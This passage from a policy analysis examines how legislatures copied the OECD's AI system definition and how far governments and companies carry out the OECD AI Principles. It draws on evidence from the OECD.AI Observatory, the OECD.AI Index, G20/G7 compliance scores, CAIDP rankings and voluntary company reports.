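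This reply works for spam filters but not for credit scores. Once a use is on the high-risk list, the definition determines whether the bank must manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. Two banks could refuse the same applicant for the same reasons and have different duties because one used a regression and the other a neural network. A short formula is easier to inspect, which is an argument for treating the two differently, but excluding simple systems from the definition also removes the assurance. The OECD's explanation handles that argument better, because simple systems still count as AI and still need assurance, though providing it may take less work.

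### The wording in other laws

Outside the EU, legislators have copied the definition with varying fidelity, and Japan's did not copy it at all.

| Law | Status | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | In force since January 2021 | The 2019 text almost word for word, plus a description of how systems perceive, model and infer |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Open for signature since September 2024; takes effect after five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe members | The 2023 text almost word for word |
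| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since January 2026 | The 2023 text without autonomy or adaptiveness |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A shortened 2023 text, with no list of outputs and no adaptiveness |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | A mixture: "infers" and adaptiveness from 2023, "real" environments and given objectives from 2019 |
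| Japan's AI Promotion Act | In force since 2025 | Technologies that artificially replace human abilities such as cognition, reasoning and judgement |

The resemblances are good evidence of borrowing, since drafters working independently would not arrive at a phrase like "explicit or implicit objectives". They are weaker evidence of whom each legislature borrowed from, because a state legislator can copy the OECD's words from another text without having heard of the Recommendation. The Texas wording is nearly identical to that of a Colorado law passed a year earlier. California calls AI an "engineered or machine-based system", a phrase found in a 2023 risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, which adapted its definition from the OECD's and from the international technical standard.

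A law that copies the OECD's definition keeps the old wording when the OECD revises it. The US Congress wrote the 2019 text into statute, and President Biden relied on that statute in his executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The OECD replaced its definition nine days later. The order has since been revoked, but the statute still contains the 2019 definition. Japan's choice is striking for another reason, because Japan was one of the two jurisdictions the OECD named when explaining why it wanted alignment.

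The laws that use the definition impose very different duties. The US federal act organises government research and imposes no duties on companies. Texas mainly prohibits certain intentional abuses, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm. In California, the definition has little effect on which models SB 53 covers, because the law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that excludes nearly everything the definition covers. Countries that join the Council of Europe convention can either apply its obligations directly to private companies or deal with those companies through other measures.

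A broader survey, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in rules on general-purpose AI. It covered the EU and 19 countries that host no leading AI developer. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which included risk assessment and incident reporting, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

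Shared wording does not guarantee a shared interpretation, even between the OECD and the European Commission, the two bodies that worked hardest to align their texts. The Commission cites the OECD's memorandum in its guidelines and adopts its distinction between building a system and using it, but the two appear to disagree about whether some chess programs are AI systems. In explaining its definition, the OECD discusses Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an AI system that owed its good moves to its ability to reason about how a game might continue. The Commission says a chess program may fall outside the definition if it searches through possible moves and replies and scores the resulting positions without having learned from data, which is largely how Deep Blue played.

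## Whether governments and companies carry the principles out

Anyone can check whether a legislature has copied the OECD's definition into law. It is harder to find out whether governments retrain displaced workers, or whether companies explain their systems to the people affected. Most of the evidence comes from the OECD, which relies heavily on what governments and companies tell it.

### The Policy Observatory

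In February 2020, the OECD opened the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a public website built around a database of national AI policies. Twice a year, the OECD invites a contact person in each participating government to describe each initiative in a structured survey, with details such as its budget and target groups. Anyone can search the database by country, type of policy or target group.

The site also has an incident monitor and a catalogue of tools. The monitor tracks harm from AI through reports in the international press, because many incidents are never disclosed publicly. A rise in its count could therefore mean more harm or just more coverage. The catalogue lists methods for making AI trustworthy, which organisations submit themselves. In early 2024 it held over 700 tools, 34 of them specifically for generative AI.

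In January 2024 the policy database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The 46 adhering countries and the European Union had reported 850 of them. Forty-one Adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were developing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. The number of countries with strategies has continued to grow, especially among lower-income economies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

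The OECD concluded in its five-year report that Adherents were implementing the Recommendation. But the counts measure activity rather than results, because a strategy enters the database when a government reports it, whether or not anyone later funds it. The OECD noted that few governments other than Canada had set up ways to monitor and evaluate their strategies. The Principles are also so broad that almost any AI policy fits one of them. A research grant falls under Principle 2.1 and a programming course under 2.4, and a government might well have funded both without the Recommendation.

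Governments' digital policy in general has a similar gap between plans and delivery. The OECD's 2026 review of digital government covered 36 members and eight candidates for membership. Members' average score rose from 0.61 in 2023 to 0.70 in 2025, but the headline of Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* indicates that the OECD still thought governments needed to get better at delivery.

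### What governments told the OECD

In December 2023 the OECD sent a questionnaire to the government delegates who work on AI policy in its committees. Most Adherents reported positive outcomes from adhering, and a few were neutral. They said the Principles gave them a foundation for national policy and helped them align it with other countries' policies. Italy, South Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye had drawn on the Principles in their national strategies, and Denmark and Ireland had put them into guidelines for the public sector.

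The main difficulty was turning the values-based principles into "practical, actionable measures". An official trying to make a benefits system fair, for example, must decide which errors to count and which groups to compare, and the Recommendation does not help with either choice. Some Adherents also lacked money or technical knowledge. Several thought the Principles might not be enough without regulation, and one wanted more work on whether they are effective. These delegates help oversee the Recommendation and had little reason to call it a failure, so their complaints are more informative than their praise.

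The OECD's chart of the opportunities that governments see in generative AI is based on only 17 responses, and its chart of the risks on seven. The OECD wrote that "most Adherents" viewed cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks, but seven responses cannot establish that for 46 adhering countries. It summarised opinions of the Principles themselves with words such as "most", "several" and "some", without giving numbers.

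Adherents asked for more practical guidance, and in 2026 the OECD released an AI Policy Toolkit alongside the due diligence guidance it had written for companies. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes a "non-prescriptive" resource in which officials can search for examples of other countries' policies and adapt them. The OECD developed it partly through workshops in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa, where few governments had a say in the original text. The toolkit could save ministries that want to apply the principles a good deal of work, but because it prescribes nothing, outsiders cannot use it to judge whether a government is carrying them out.

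### The OECD.AI Index

Some Adherents had also asked for benchmarking. The OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index on 19 February 2026, after two years of work with an expert group. The index has five components, one for each policy recommendation: research and development, the wider AI ecosystem, governance and the policy environment, skills and the labour market, and international co-operation.

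The OECD (2026) built these components from 28 AI-specific indicators. Its statisticians made national data comparable and estimated missing values. They then converted the indicators to a common scale, since sums of money and numbers of people cannot be added together. Finally, they weighted and combined the indicators. A country's result therefore depends partly on choices about weights and missing data, as in any composite index.

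The OECD presents the results by component and in country profiles, and says the index is not meant as a ranking. The index also does not provide "an absolute measure of implementation". A country with a good result compares well with other OECD members on these indicators, but may not have done what it promised in 2019. The OECD plans to update the index every year but advises care in comparing years, because the indicators and data may change. This makes the index less useful for tracking progress, which is one of its stated purposes.

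The index covers only OECD members, so it leaves out Adherents such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, though the OECD hopes to add them. More importantly, none of its components corresponds to a values-based principle, so a government could do well on research, infrastructure and skills while its own agencies used unfair or unexplained systems. The OECD had earlier said the index would seek to cover all aspects of the Principles and would capture trust and environmental impacts, among other things. It still describes the published version as "anchored in the ten OECD AI Principles". The design is probably narrower because research spending is much easier to compare across countries than fairness.

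### Scores from outside the OECD

The G20 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, checks whether governments keep the promises they make at summits. It selects priority commitments from each summit and gathers public information on what each member did in the following months. Each member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, and the group converts the average to a percentage. These percentages make compliance look better than it is, because the score would be 50% even if every member complied only partially.

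The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gives all 20 members, including China, Russia and the United States, full marks on AI. They had promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI", which a government can do largely by attending meetings. Members did worse on a commitment from the 2024 Rio de Janeiro summit about the transparency of digital platforms. In its interim assessment, the G20 Research Group gave Italy, Mexico and the United States −1 and most other members 0.

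| Commitments assessed | Score |
|---|---|
| G20, 2023: co-operation and discussion on AI governance | 100% |
| G20, 2024: transparency of digital platforms (interim) | 55% |
| G20, 2024: all 13 commitments assessed (final) | 70% |
| G7, all years: 22 commitments on digital technology, AI and quantum technology | 74% |
| G7, 2025: six commitments on the same subjects (by December 2025) | 83% |

The overall figure for Rio comes from the G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*. Its sister group, the G7 Research Group, scores the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies. Scott's *G7 France* counts 70 commitments on digital technology, AI and quantum technology from the 2025 summit, so the G7 Research Group's score for that year covers fewer than a tenth of them. Rapson and Kirton (2024) used a stricter measure, the share of all summit commitments that members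 had fully met, and put it at 62% for the G7 and 54% for the G20.

None of these scores measures the OECD's ten provisions directly, but they suggest that governments find it easier to keep promises to talk than promises that require changes from companies. Two G20 commitments are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds for the Recommendation, governments should find Principle 2.5, on international co-operation, much easier to honour than Principle 1.3, on transparency.

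The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, scores countries on the Principles. *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026) describes CAIDP's latest index, which sorts 90 countries into five tiers using 12 metrics. Two of the metrics are whether a country has endorsed the OECD AI Principles and whether it has implemented them. Others include public participation, algorithmic transparency and endorsement of the Council of Europe's AI convention. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2023) gave Canada, France, Japan and South Korea top scores on the implementation metric.

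CAIDP's staff and volunteers judge governments from public documents, so countries do not assess themselves, but the results also depend on what CAIDP values. South Korea was among the five leaders in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) but dropped to the second tier in the 2026 edition, although its binding AI Basic Act had taken effect in January 2026. Japan, whose AI law has no hard sanctions, stayed in the top tier, and Herald Business cites Japan's signing of the Council of Europe convention as a significant reason. CAIDP had campaigned for that convention. Rotenberg, CAIDP's executive director, also credits Canada with advancing an AI bill, though he notes in the same presentation that it failed to pass.

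### What companies disclose

The values-based principles also apply to companies, but companies do not report to the Observatory's policy survey. The closest equivalent for them is a reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct. The G7 agreed the code in 2023 for organisations developing advanced AI, and it builds on the OECD AI Principles. The OECD designed the framework at the G7's request and launched it in February 2025. Organisations take part voluntarily, and the OECD publishes their reports.

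Organisations answer questions on seven themes that cover the code's 11 actions, including risk evaluation, incident management and ways to show where content came from. Twenty-five reports appeared in 2025. The OECD simplified the framework in May 2026, partly to attract smaller companies, and added tick-box answers so readers could count how many organisations report a given practice. It received 31 reports between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

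According to early findings in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Of these, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's lifecycle. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the underlying model, the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. One of the eight, a very small company, asks what each tool "could do without human action".

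The low number for whole-system assessment matters because an agent built on a harmless model can still do damage if someone connects it to a payment system. Some of the other 18 organisations may do such assessments without mentioning them. Selection is a larger problem, because organisations chose to take part and described their own practices. Companies with poor safeguards have every reason to stay away, while those with good safeguards can use their reports as advertising. The software company Salesforce makes that commercial case openly in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. The increase from 25 reports to 31 is also weak evidence of progress, since the questions changed and the OECD had made participation easier.

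Some of the practices in these reports may also exist because of binding law. The French AI safety centre CeSIA compared the 2026 questions with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80% of the questions concern requirements that the EU rules cover, and 58% of those (a little under half of all the questions) align strongly or partially with them. A company can therefore reuse evidence it prepared for EU compliance. In such cases, the voluntary framework's main contribution is to make some of that evidence public.

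### The United States and misinformation

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan recommended that the standards agency NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

The United States adheres to the Recommendation, whose Principle 1.2 has called on AI actors since 2024 to address misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI. Principle 1.2 also lists diversity among the values they should respect, and Principle 1.1 includes environmental sustainability.

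The Council's Principle 1.2 calls for both addressing misinformation and protecting freedom of expression. Deleting misinformation from the NIST framework, the main federal guide to AI risk, abandons the first of these. The US government has a partial defence, because the plan's stated aim in this passage was to protect free speech. The framework is also voluntary, so companies can still deal with false content without the reference, and elsewhere the plan proposes measures against fake evidence in court. In its 2024 report to ministers, the OECD had cited the same framework, which used the OECD's system for classifying AI, as an example of its influence on national policy.

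Rotenberg goes further and says the Trump administration has "effectively abandoned its commitments". He also points to the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI and the US withdrawal from 66 international organisations. That verdict is too sweeping if judged on the Recommendation alone. The first Trump administration accepted the 2019 text, which had no clause on misinformation; the clause was added under Biden. Stanford HAI also found that state legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills while federal policy shifted towards deregulation. The instruction to NIST conflicts with the Recommendation, but the wording is too loose to make this a clear breach.

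The Recommendation does not assign anyone at the OECD to decide whether an Adherent is following it. Other governments can object in committee, where the United States also has a seat, and the next report on implementation is not due until 2029. An Adherent can therefore depart from a provision a year after agreeing to it without formally answering to anyone.

### Whether soft law works here

Critics of the Recommendation can point out that adherents say the values-based principles are hard to apply, that nobody enforces them, and that most of the evidence that governments follow them comes from those governments. Few of the provisions on general-purpose AI in Schwab and colleagues' survey were binding, which suggests that governments that adopt soft law often go on to adopt more of it.

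Defenders can reply that the realistic alternative in 2019 was no agreement. Governments agreed on the Recommendation in about a year, whereas the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption in the EU alone. The Recommendation also gave legislators a shared vocabulary, most visibly the definition of an AI system, and created a forum where officials regularly have to tell their peers what they have done.

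The claim about vocabulary has the best support, because anyone can read the borrowed wording. The effect of peer pressure is more doubtful, because it works by embarrassing governments that fall behind, and the OECD has declined to rank them or to say how fully each has implemented the text. Soft law may also suit some countries better than others. Herald Business argues that Japan's light-touch AI law fits a business culture that values safety and compliance, but can leave gaps in protection and is harder to enforce against foreign companies than the EU's AI Act.

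Much of the disagreement is over whether to compare the Recommendation with a binding law, as critics do, or with having no agreement at all, as defenders do. Neither comparison shows what governments would have done without it, and the available data cannot show this either.

It is hard to tell from the policy database whether adhering to the Recommendation led governments to adopt more AI policies. By January 2024, Adherents had reported an average of about 18 initiatives each, compared with about seven for other jurisdictions. But most Adherents are rich countries with large administrations, which would probably have produced more AI policies anyway. Nearly all of them adhered on the same day in May 2019, when national AI strategies were already spreading, and there is no similar group of countries that stayed out to compare them with. ChatGPT then gave every government a new reason to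 act, whether or not it had adhered.

Governments also influenced the Principles. Japan raised AI governance at the G7 in 2016, which, according to Herald Business, eventually led to the OECD AI Principles. When Japan's later policies match the Principles, this is most likely because Japan helped to write its existing preferences into them.

The few countries that adhered later, such as Egypt and Singapore, might offer a better test, since researchers could compare their policies before and after adhering. But a government that chooses to adhere has probably already decided to take AI policy seriously. Researchers would still need drafts or interviews showing that officials changed a particular policy because of the Recommendation.
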